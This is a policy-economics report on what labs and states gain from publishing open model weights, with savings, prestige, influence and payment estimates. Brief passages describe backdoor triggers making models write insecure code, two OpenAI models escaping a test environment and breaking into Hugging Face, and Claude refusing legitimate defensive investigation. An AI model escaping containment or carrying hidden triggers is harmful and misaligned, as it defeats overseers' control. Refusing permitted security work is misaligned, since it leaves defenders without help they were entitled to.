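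Users could have saved that sum but didn't, so they wouldn't lose it if open releases stopped. It may also be too high. At similar prices and benchmark scores, open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. Users may misunderstand open models, for example by believing that running one exposes a company's data to its competitors. Closed models may also have real advantages, such as reliability that benchmarks don't measure or a large supplier that accepts legal responsibility. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found almost no relationship between a model's price and its use. This doesn't prove that users ignore price, because expensive models are usually better, but it casts doubt on whether most users would switch to save money.

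Nagle and Yue's smaller estimate is more useful to a state. For this estimate, they calculated what users of open models would have paid after switching to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5% of the whole market, or $350 million to $1.23 billion worldwide. Open models had about 4.2% of revenue, so this implies their users would have paid between a quarter and four fifths more. That increase is much smaller than the gap in average prices because closed labs also sell small, cheap models that can replace many open ones.

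This calculation resembles earlier work on free software. *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every firm that used it had to write its own copy. The second figure is about 2,000 times the first, so such an estimate depends heavily on what people would use instead. If open models disappeared, most firms would rent a closed model, as Nagle and Yue assume, and few would train their own.

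The smaller estimate leaves out some savings. OpenRouter has no record of companies that run models on their own machines, and Nagle and Yue excluded models that users had trained further. They also think cheap open models probably hold down the prices of closed ones. If closed labs could have charged 5% more without that competition, their existing customers would have paid an extra $1.7 billion, more than the upper estimate.

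Open models are also much more popular now than in 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026). Open models cost less per token, so token shares exaggerate the change in spending, but users are probably saving several times as much as when Nagle and Yue collected their data.

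### Savings from other countries' models

A country's users can download foreign weights as easily as domestic ones, so only part of what they save from open models depends on the country's own labs. Suppose users in one country pay $3 billion a year for AI that would cost them $5 billion if there were no open models. Open models then save them $2 billion a year. If only the country's own labs stopped releasing weights, foreign open models might keep the bill to $3.2 billion, in which case the domestic releases account for $200 million of the savings.

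On this reasoning, French users would lose little money if Mistral closed all its models, since they could still download Chinese and American ones. Even China might not lose much. If every Chinese lab had stopped releasing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Chinese users could have used Amazon's Ergo instead. Closed models reached Kimi's score on Raschka's index 84 days after they reached Ergo's, so losing Kimi would have set those users back about three months.

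Chinese officials could reasonably want more protection than that calculation suggests, because Amazon might stop releasing models or the American government might restrict them. A domestic open model is insurance against both. As in the earlier example of three interchangeable models, this insurance would be worth more to a payer who was also trying to stop American labs.

A state could also make AI cheap at home without publishing the weights, by subsidizing API access or having its labs supply private copies to hospitals and factories. If a deal allowed these arrangements, domestic users might lose hardly anything, though private copies can leak, as the first Llama did.

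### What foreigners believe about Chinese AI

A country has technological prestige when people elsewhere believe that it ranks highly in technology. One can write the prestige gained from open release as

$$P = v\,(b_O - b_A)$$

where b_O is the percentage of foreigners who think the country leads in AI if its labs publish weights, and b_A is the percentage under the best alternative. The value the state puts on one more percentage point is v.

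DeepSeek's R1 affected what commentators believed. GZERO Media wrote that its release suddenly called America's lead into question. ThePrint quotes Liu Dian of Fudan University, who thought DeepSeek was "fundamentally rewriting the game". *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 set off a fall in technology shares in July 2026 and that people called it another "DeepSeek moment".

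Chinese leaders have made openness part of their message abroad. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for preventing "new historical injustice in AI", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The speech is only weak evidence that Beijing sees some diplomatic value in open models, because Xi gave up nothing by making it.

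Several surveys have asked people which country is ahead. Lowy Institute's *US–China technological competition* reports which country Australians in 2025 expected to be ahead in the world's most important technologies in ten years. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Futurism gives some of the results by country.

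| Survey | Respondents | China ahead | US ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute, 2025 | Australians | 58% | 12% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Americans | 36% | 12% |
| Public First, 2026 | Americans | 24% | 51% |
| Public First, 2026 | Canadians | 40% | 27% |
| Public First, 2026 | Mexicans | 49% | 36% |

Many people outside China evidently think it leads in AI or soon will, but poll results vary widely. The share of Americans who put their own country ahead was four times as high in Public First's poll as in Pew's. Pew let people answer that the two countries were about equal, which 18% did, and another 33% weren't sure. Public First's answers for Americans add up to 100% without an "equal" option, so the choice of answers probably explains part of the difference. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes "a clear majority" for China in 11 of the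 15 countries, but one of the 11 is Canada, where the figure was only 40%.

None of these results shows how much a release changed people's opinions, because that would require asking the same question before and after the release. Lowy ran its survey after R1 came out and has no earlier result to compare it with. Pew finished its interviews on 28 June, 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so it could measure K3's effect on American opinion by asking the question again, though other news since then would make that effect harder to isolate.

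Broader surveys are even harder to connect to AI. In a Pew poll conducted between February and May 2026, more people viewed China favourably than the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories. An Associated Press report attributes the shift in opinion partly to tensions between the Trump administration and America's allies (WRVO, 2026). The United States and Israel also began a war against Iran during the polling period. Brand Finance, a consultancy that surveys more than 150,000 people a year about countries' reputations, ranks China first for innovation and for advanced science and technology. Those rankings could reflect electric cars or space missions as much as language models.

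Prestige might earn money by attracting foreign investment. In the same survey, a country's reputation for education and science was the third strongest influence on whether respondents would recommend investing there (Jagodzinski 2026, *Global Soft Power Index*). If a better reputation does bring in investment, part of v has a market price, and an analyst who counts that investment separately should leave it out of P.

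### Whether a closed model would have done as well

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and most of K3's fame came before then. Wallstreetcn's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值* reports that Moonshot's name spread through American AI companies almost overnight after the launch. The fall in technology shares also followed the launch. People were reacting to a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. As with Moonshot's new business customers that month, the promise of weights may have helped, but a closed K3 would probably have had much the same effect.

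The public also met DeepSeek mainly through its free chatbot, which reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025. DeepSeek could have offered the same app with a closed model. The following month, Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the heads of Huawei and the carmaker BYD. Such an invitation is an honour that a firm can earn through commercial and technical success, without giving its products away.

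France has treated Mistral as a national champion. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, backed the company in 2023 and again in September 2025, after Mistral had kept the weights of its Medium 3 model private. The armed forces don't need public weights, since Mistral can install private copies for them. France seems to care more about having a strong French lab than about whether foreigners can download its models.

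Openness could still add to a country's reputation in ways that an API can't. Outsiders can examine and test a published model without depending on the lab's servers, so they may find its results more convincing. A published model can also reach more people, especially when the lab is short of chips, as Moonshot was after K3's launch. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that releasing the weights makes use of computing capacity that other firms have already built. A closed K3 would have had fewer users abroad, at least until Moonshot found more chips.

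Open weights may do more to increase trust in a country's models than to raise the country's perceived rank in AI. People in Public First's poll trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and American ones, while opinion on Chinese models was sharply divided. A company that distrusts China can run Kimi K3 on its own machines and send no data to Moonshot. That makes the company more willing to use the model without necessarily raising its opinion of the quality of Chinese AI, which may already have been high.

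An experiment could separate the effect of openness from that of a strong model. Researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same news story about a new Chinese model, except that one version says the weights are free to download and the other says the model is available only through an API. Both groups would then rate their agreement that "China is a world leader in technology", a question from *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of TikTok and Americans' views of China. The difference between the groups would be an estimate of b_O − b_A, although one story in a survey has less effect than weeks of real coverage.

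### Public money for labs that publish weights

A government that invests in an open lab gets shares in return, so its full investment is not the price it pays for prestige. If it invests I and expects returns with a present value of E, it gives up only I − E. For example, a state that invests 1 billion yuan and expects returns with a present value of 950 million pays 50 million for everything else it wants, which may include jobs, independence from foreign suppliers and control over the lab as well as prestige. If the state expects to make a profit, its investment doesn't show how much it would pay for these other benefits.

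China's national AI fund has 60 billion yuan (about $8.9 billion) and can invest only in AI. Ning found about 16 of its investments in company registers and news reports. The fund bought 0.28% of DeepSeek for about 980 million yuan and led Moonshot's $3.5 billion funding round. Outsiders could trace about 5.4 billion yuan of spending from its first 21 months, less than a tenth of its money.

At the price the fund paid for its stake, DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan, close to the $52 billion in the regulatory filing that Beliūnas cites. The fund therefore probably paid about the same per share as other investors. Even if a tenth of what it spent was a deliberate overpayment, it gave up only 98 million yuan, or about $14 million. Liang put in about 20 times as much as the fund, although people had expected another state fund to lead the round, according to the South China Morning Post.

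The fund also put 1.4 billion yuan into Kling, a video generator that the Chinese company Kuaishou offers as a closed service. This is the fund's largest known stake, so rewarding open release is probably not its purpose. The government's stated aims are broader. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, describes public investment in Moonshot and its competitors as a move towards technological self-sufficiency.

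A Chinese start-up that raises a lot of money at home will probably have some state shareholders whether or not it publishes weights. State-linked investors supplied over 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in April the country's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without permission, which leaves them more dependent on Chinese investors.

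Such an investment can gain value quickly. State-owned China Mobile took part in Moonshot's May 2026 funding round at a valuation of $20 billion. In July, new investors put in $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, which included the new money, so the existing shares were worth $31.5 billion. If the May valuation also included the money raised in that round, China Mobile had made about 58% on paper in two months. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, and Fortune reports that DeepSeek could list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. The listings would give the companies' state investors a public market in which to sell their shares.

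Hidden subsidies would be better evidence, because a state makes no profit from providing cheap electricity or free computing. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi doubts that outsiders can ever fully establish how far Chinese labs depend on state support. Chinese budget records might show that support, but the analyst would still have to find out whether closed labs got the same help.

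Grants for open models are easier to interpret, because the governments get no shares and the money depends on openness. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for scientists. The European Union is contributing about €20 million to OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages. The sums suggest that these governments value open models at tens of millions of dollars at least, but mostly because the models help researchers and speakers of smaller languages. A payer trying to stop frontier releases could leave such projects alone.

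### Asking citizens what prestige is worth

Economists have put a price on national pride in sport by asking people how much they would pay for it. Humphreys, Johnson, Mason and Whitehead, in *Estimating the Value of Medal Success in the Olympic Games* (2018), surveyed Canadians before and after the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. They asked about Own the Podium, a programme that funded extra support for potential medal winners. Canadians' stated willingness to pay was well above the programme's cost.

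Researchers could use a similar survey about AI to ask people how much extra tax they would pay for their country to lead. So far, surveys have mostly measured how important people think leadership is. Pew found that 43% of Americans think it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% think it is not too important or not important at all. Many Americans care, but someone who calls leadership very important might be willing to pay $500 a year for it or nothing.

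Suppose 250 million American adults would pay an average of $4 a year each, or $1 billion in total, for their country to be the recognized leader in AI. Open release would be worth only a fraction of that, because a country can also lead with a closed model. If publishing weights raised the chance of being the recognized leader by five percentage points, open release would be worth $50 million a year. The survey should therefore describe two equally capable models, one open and one closed, and ask how much more people would pay for their country to have the open one.

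Even a good survey would have limits. People tend to say they would pay more than they really would, and those who enjoy seeing their country win may not be thinking about what foreigners believe. Governments may also have different priorities from their citizens. Xi might value China's reputation in AI far more than the average Chinese taxpayer does, and a payer would have to meet his valuation.

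The offer itself could also change how much prestige is worth to the state. If China publicly accepted American money to close its models, Chinese leaders might feel humiliated and demand extra compensation. An agreement to restrict both countries' most powerful models could have the opposite effect, because it would treat China as America's equal in AI.

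## Influence over foreign users and technical standards

A state may value foreign users for influence as well as prestige. Influence here means that foreigners do or believe something they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a Kenyan bank builds its customer service on Qwen. Its programmers learn to work with Qwen and wait for Alibaba's next version, and the bank may end up renting Alibaba's machines or buying Chinese chips. Its customers may also get answers about Taiwan that suit Beijing. Each of these effects gives China a little influence.

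The earlier formula for a state's net gain included F, the value of this influence. It is roughly

$$F = n_O\,x_O - n_A\,x_A$$

where n_O is the number of foreign users if the country's labs publish their weights, and x_O is the average value to the state of its influence over each of them. The terms n_A and x_A are the same quantities under the best alternative. Publishing usually brings more users but less influence over each one, because people who hold the weights can do without the lab. With invented numbers, influence over 1,000 foreign organisations might be worth $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. If the lab stayed closed, it might have only 300 foreign API customers, but influence over each could be worth $40,000, or $12 million in total. The state would then lose influence by letting the lab publish.

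### Adoption by country of origin

Developers now download and adapt Chinese models more than those from any other country. Lambert and Brand sort their download counts by the country where each lab is based.

| Home of the lab | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

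In February 2026, developers built 70% of new derivative models on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. The share built on European models fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Models from Europe, the United States and China each accounted for more than half of all downloads in turn, so a country can lose its lead as quickly as a lab can.

These counts don't show where the users are, and users in China add nothing to China's influence abroad. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that the researchers had used. Qwen appeared in 22% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family. After statistical adjustment, Chinese open models appeared in 37.1% of such papers from Chinese institutions. Among those with no visible link to China, Chinese open models appeared in 9.2% and other open models in 18.5%.

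Chinese models look far more popular abroad when measured by their share of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter, which RedMonk cites as 63%, up from 4.5% in early 2025. Both numbers appear to cover only American companies. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports 4.5% for those companies in the first half of 2025. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes the 63% to an estimate by GuruFocus, a financial data firm, for the first week of July. The comparison is therefore between six months and a single week. Fortune (2026) gives 58% for mid-July and calls it a record, which doesn't quite fit with 63% earlier that month. Even so, the share did rise, since it was above 30% in every week from early February to the start of July.

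The figure leaves out every company outside the United States, so it can't be used to estimate Chinese influence in Africa or Southeast Asia. It also leaves out American companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, use a cloud firm's service, or run models on their own machines. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July, only 6.1% of the customers that bought any AI paid for a platform that serves open models, and some of that group presumably used American models.

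An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones. At a 75% discount, a 63% share of tokens would bring in about 30% of revenue.

Across all of OpenRouter's customers, six of the nine most used models in the week to 22 November 2026 were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Those six handled 53% of the platform's tokens, and the three American models handled 9%. On Vercel, which runs a similar service, the share of tokens handled by open models from all countries rose from 28.4% to 62% in two months of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

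DeepSeek's chatbot has spread in countries where American services face restrictions. Microsoft estimates its market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia (Euronews, 2026). It often did well where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese firms (ClickOrlando, 2026). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) also credits promotion and partnerships with Huawei for DeepSeek's growth in Africa. Chinese firms could have arranged the same defaults, promotion and partnerships for a closed chatbot. The Kimi app had more than 930,000 downloads, by one estimate, in the week after K3's launch, three times as many as the week before, although Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights (Fortune, 2026).

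### National models built on Qwen

Some public and non-profit organisations have built their own models on Chinese weights. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based a November 2025 version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. The non-profit Sunbird AI adapted Qwen to 31 Ugandan languages. In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen2.5. According to Hugging Face, open weights attract governments because a government can adapt them to local data under its own laws and run the result on machines in its own country.

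The same freedom lets a country switch models. AI Singapore had built earlier versions of SEA-LION on Llama and Google's Gemma, and the university in Abu Dhabi based its second K2 Think on its own model. South Korea tried to avoid the dependence altogether. In January 2026 its government dropped the internet company Naver from a contest to build a national model, after critics found that Naver's entry included a component from Qwen. If other governments apply the same rule, Chinese labs will struggle to win the customers whose dependence would matter most to Beijing.

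### Control over a model that users already have

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, concedes that developers cannot control weights after publishing them. To influence a user who already has the weights, a state must therefore offer or withhold something else, such as the next release, a service or hardware.

The threat to withhold the next open release is fairly weak. Suppose a ministry saves $5 million a year by running Qwen on its own machines instead of the best alternative from another country. If China denied it the next version, the ministry would keep the old one and lose only the improvement, worth perhaps $1 million a year, until another lab caught up. If the ministry had instead rented a closed Qwen through Alibaba's API, China could cut off its access overnight, which would cost the ministry the full $5 million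 a year plus the expense of switching quickly.

Using such a threat also drives other customers away. In 2026 the American government put export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then dropped them after a weeks-long dispute. OpenAI also held back several models under government pressure. Quartz reports that this left many businesses looking for alternatives, just as Chinese models were gaining American customers. Those customers can also leave the Chinese models. The start-up Lindy moved all its requests from Claude to DeepSeek in June to save money, and could presumably move them to Ergo for the same reason.

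Political content seems to give a state lasting influence because it is in the model's weights. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tests models on politically sensitive images. Two older Chinese models refused 9.0% and 11.1% of the prompts. The newest, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused 0.1%, less than any non-Chinese model tested. As the title indicates, Chinese models have moved towards answering with the state's framing, which users are less likely to notice than a refusal.

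The Chinese model families in the study have about 174 million downloads, compared with 19 million for the others. These counts give an idea of how far the framing could spread, but a company that uses Qwen to read invoices will hardly ever see it. Every model, Chinese or not, left out expected facts in at least 77% of its answers, so replacing a Chinese model wouldn't necessarily give users a full account.

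Users who notice the political content can train much of it out. Perplexity, an AI search company, did this to DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025 and published the result as R1 1776. Other people do similar work, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces 38% of the uncensored models it found to Chinese originals. Most businesses probably won't retrain the models. But a state that wants to control what foreigners read would do better with a closed chatbot, because the state can change the answers at any time and users can't.

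A hidden trigger would be a more dangerous form of control. A lab could in principle train a model to, for example, write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious with models whose origins they can't fully examine, partly because the models might send data home. Weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but software that acts on a model's instructions can. A trigger might be very valuable to an intelligence service, but probably only once, because if anyone found it, foreign users would distrust every other model from that country.

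### Formal standards and common habits

Wide use might also let a country set technical standards. Committees write the formal ones, and at the International Organization for Standardization each member country's standards body has one vote, so a billion downloads give China no extra votes. Its experts can point to a popular model as proof that a method works, but a good paper or a successful closed product would help them in much the same way.

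In telecoms, firms profit from formal standards partly because they own patents on the technology that the standards require. Huawei reported patent royalties of $560 million for 2022. DeepSeek earns no comparable income from its MIT licence.

Other standards arise when so many people use a format or tool that everyone else has to support it. Chinese labs have mostly adopted formats that American companies created. DeepSeek's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so developers can switch between the two by changing a few lines of code. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* describes OpenRouter as a market for "interchangeable intelligence", where developers buy enough quality for each task. Anthropic created another common format, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other software. OpenAI and Anthropic set these standards while keeping their best models closed.

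Even the licences for open models may follow an American design. The US-based Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW because software licences are poorly suited to models. RedMonk reports that OpenMDW already covers 19 Nvidia models and others from IBM, Poolside and BAAI, a research institute in Beijing. In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve it as an open-source licence. Approval would bring a licence already in use closer to being a formal standard, but objections may still prevent it.

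One could estimate the value of setting a format by how much conversion work it saves the country's own firms. If it saved them $20,000 on each of 1,000 foreign contracts a year, it would be worth $20 million a year to them. For China, this value is close to zero as long as Chinese models use OpenAI's format, however many tokens those models handle.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Hardware could create longer dependence than software, because data centres keep their chips for years while a developer can replace a model in a day. Nvidia's chips have an advantage because programmers have spent almost two decades writing software for CUDA, its programming system. If a popular model also runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips, foreign hosts have less reason to insist on Nvidia's.

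DeepSeek has done some of the work needed for this. In the leaked transcript, Liang reportedly said Huawei had allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than larger Chinese internet companies received. According to ChinaTalk, he said DeepSeek needed them less than its competitors because it could acquire some "noncompliant chips". He said it was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. He expected Nvidia's software advantage to erode. In December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run models on Ascend chips. TechNode reports that DeepSeek said these chips already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash.

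Liang's explanation allows a rough estimate by revealed preference. If the 16,000 chips cost $10,000 each and DeepSeek could have bought the same computing power elsewhere for 20% less (both invented figures), it paid an extra $32 million to support Chinese hardware. It may have paid part of that to keep good relations with Beijing or to insure against losing its other chips.

Little of this value depends on publishing weights. DeepSeek can run a closed model on Huawei's chips in its own data centres and publish the chip software separately for other Chinese labs to use. Foreign hosts need a copy of the model, but DeepSeek could license one to them privately.

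Huawei must also have chips to sell abroad. Epoch AI finds that it makes far fewer than Nvidia, and Chinese firms already want them. Suppose open release leads foreign hosts to buy 20,000 Ascend chips a year, at a profit of $3,000 each. Huawei earns an extra $60 million if it would not otherwise have sold those chips, but nothing extra if it would have sold them in China at the same price. China might still prefer the foreign sales because they make foreign buyers dependent on Chinese chips, though each exported chip leaves one fewer for Chinese labs.

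### How governments have acted

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It called for a supportive environment for open models but left labs free to decide whether to release theirs openly. It also proposed exporting full packages of American chips, models, software and standards to allies, which suggests the government considered models most useful when they came with American hardware. The plan is weak evidence of open models' value, because the government gave up almost nothing by endorsing them.

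Less than a week after Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, White House officials floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. DW reports that President Trump threatened to block access and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. A ban would have forced many companies to pay more for AI. If American firms spent $500 million a year on Chinese models and replacements cost twice as much, the ban would cost them an extra $500 million a year. Imposing it would show that the government valued the benefits at least that highly, but threatening to impose it is much weaker evidence. The government may also have mainly wanted to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the Chinese labs had allegedly copied.

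In a letter of 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell and other signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training data, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also asked officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on open models, so the letter is better evidence of their own savings and sales than of America's influence abroad.

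Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a ban would also fail to reduce China's influence elsewhere. It compares AI with electric cars, where high American tariffs kept Chinese cars out of the United States but Chinese makers came to dominate other markets. On this view, the better response is to publish American models that foreigners prefer. Amazon and Meta have since published models for commercial reasons, so the American government may get much of that benefit without paying for it.

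In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public and gives open-source exports a simpler licensing process. The simpler process suggests that officials probably expect a net gain from open-source exports, since they made these easier to license while proposing to restrict others. The exemption is weaker evidence, because trying to control weights that anyone can already download would be pointless.

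Even a simplified licence lets officials refuse, and they may want that power in case a future model is too dangerous or too valuable to give away. China could therefore gain on balance from openly releasing today's models but lose from releasing much stronger ones. Someone negotiating with Beijing over the strongest models might find that it had already decided to withhold some of them.

### When rivals and attackers get the model

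A state that lets its labs publish weights can't choose who benefits. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's first Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Chinese releases also help American firms. Nvidia offers a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western labs use Chinese models as teachers when training their own, such as Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines. If this help lets American labs catch up in open models, China loses some of the foreign users it hoped to influence.

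Both attackers and defenders can use open models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated studying an attack like carrying one out. According to Brookings, the company used Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2 instead. An American company thus used a Chinese model to defend itself against American ones. This was good publicity for Z.ai, the model's developer, but gave the Chinese government no leverage over Hugging Face.

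The security cost to the publishing state is the extra damage it suffers minus what its defenders gain, counted only until attackers could have used an equally good open model from elsewhere. Suppose a country loses $50 billion a year to cyberattacks. A new open model raises those losses by 1%, defenders who use the model reduce them by 0.4%, and a foreign lab publishes an equal model after four months. The release costs the country about $100 million, which could easily exceed what it gains in influence. A much more capable model could raise losses by far more than 1%, which would give the state its own reasons to stop the release.

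Harm that an open model causes abroad doesn't reduce the releasing state's gain unless the affected countries retaliate. The United States put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in 2025 and has threatened to add Moonshot. Australia and Germany have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek. These measures make it harder to win foreign users, and they may do more than the harm to lower what Beijing would demand in return for stopping a release.

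## Working out the minimum acceptable payment

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a lab or a state would accept for withholding AI weights. The closest work concerns treaties on developing AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to share AI resources and technology with countries that sign, mainly to attract those that aren't at the forefront. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state's choice between joining an agreement and racing ahead, based on its chance of winning the race, the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe. With plausible values, even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. If it wouldn't join, the state that is behind could offer it concessions. Neither paper estimates how much would have to be offered.

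Payments in other industries show how hard it is for an outsider to find the minimum. In 2007 Ecuador offered not to drill for oil under part of Yasuní national park in return for $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from drilling. It had received only about $13 million by 2013, when it gave up the plan. Ecuador might have accepted less than it asked for. Germany got better information in 2020 by having owners of coal power stations bid against each other for compensation to close. It was willing to pay up to €165,000 per megawatt, but the average winning bid in the first round was about €66,000.

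Labs have made no such bids, so the net gain has to be estimated from its parts. Each of the three cases below gives the value of releasing one flagship model, compared with selling it only through an API. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The low column combines the assumptions that lead to a low price, and the high column those that lead to a high one, so the true figure is unlikely to be at either end.

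Most gains fade as the model ages. If a gain starts at g a year and halves every h years, and the discount rate is r, its total value is

$$V = \frac{g}{\ln 2/h + \ln(1+r)}$$

At a discount rate of 10%, a gain that halves every six, nine or eighteen months is worth about 0.7, 1.0 or 1.8 times its starting yearly rate. Jamison and Yu give some support for the two shorter periods. They estimate that about half of a model's quality carries over to its successor, and major generations arrive every six to nine months. Eighteen months would suit a lab whose customers find it unusually hard to leave.

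### A platform funded by advertising

This case resembles Meta releasing another Muse Spark model. Meta hasn't published the figures needed, so almost every entry is an assumption.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of running its own AI | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Assumed |
| Part saved through outsiders' improvements | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | Assumed |
| Saving on its own AI | 10 | 50 | 200 | Calculated |
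| Loss if a supplier exploited it | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Reported for Apple's 2021 change |
| Fall in the yearly chance of that loss | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | Assumed |
| Value of independence | 0 | 10 | 50 | Calculated |
| Easier hiring | 5 | 10 | 25 | Assumed |
| Licence fees, goodwill and political support | 0 | 20 | 100 | Assumed |
| API profit it would have made if closed | −100 | −40 | −20 | Assumed |
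| Extra legal risk | −12 | −6 | −3 | Assumed |
| Net gain per year at release | −97 | 44 | 352 | Calculated |
| Years' worth | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Assumed |
| One-off safety and support work | −20 | −10 | −5 | Assumed |
| **Net gain** | **−88** | **34** | **629** | Calculated |

The middle column gives 50 + 10 + 10 + 20 − 40 − 6 = 44 a year, and 44 × 1.0 − 10 = 34, so the minimum acceptable payment would be about $34 million. In the low column, the platform is better off keeping the model closed, so it would need no payment.

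Most of the difference between the middle and high results comes from how much Meta saves on its own AI. On a bill of $10 billion, each extra 0.1% saved through outsiders' work is worth $10 million a year. The calculation leaves out the credibility Zuckerberg would lose by breaking his promise to support open models, which would raise the price. But if the payer let Meta keep publishing small models, Meta might keep all $20 million in fees, goodwill and political support, which would lower the middle price to $14 million.

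### A start-up that sells services

More figures are available for Moonshot. According to *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026), more than 70% of its revenue came from the API in June 2026, when its annual recurring revenue passed $300 million. The API therefore brought in at least $210 million a year. The rest came mostly from subscriptions, which the calculation treats as unaffected by the release.

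Let R be the lab's API revenue with open weights, m its gross margin, H the sales of other hosts, and s the average licence fee they pay. The lab's yearly service profit if it publishes is

$$O = mR + sH$$

If it stays closed, it loses the share u of its API sales that openness brought in. It wins a share f of what the hosts would have sold, and can raise its price by a proportion p. Supposing that customers buy as much as before at the higher price, its profit is

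$$A = (m+p)\,[R(1-u)+fH]$$

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API revenue with open weights (R) | 210 | 210 | 210 | Reported |
| Gross margin (m) | 50% | 50% | 50% | Assumed |
| Other hosts' sales of the model (H) | 200 | 200 | 200 | Assumed |
| Average licence fee (s) | 5% | 15% | 30% | Assumed |
| API sales that openness brings in (u) | 10% | 20% | 40% | Assumed |
| Hosts' sales it would win if closed (f) | 60% | 30% | 10% | Assumed |
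| Price rise if closed (p) | 20% | 10% | 0% | Assumed |
| Service profit if it publishes (O) | 115 | 135 | 165 | Calculated |
| Service profit if it stays closed (A) | 216 | 137 | 73 | Calculated |
| Hiring, goodwill and extra capital | 3 | 23 | 85 | Assumed |
| Extra safety and support work | −5 | −3 | −2 | Assumed |
| Net gain per year at release | −103 | 18 | 175 | Calculated |
| Years' worth | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Assumed |
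| **Net gain** | **−72** | **18** | **315** | Calculated |

In the middle column, the lab earns 105 from its API and 30 in fees if it publishes. If it stays closed, it has sales of 168 + 60 = 228 at the old price and a profit of 137. Publishing leaves the service business worse off by 2, but the other benefits outweigh that loss, for a net gain of 135 − 137 + 23 − 3 = 18.

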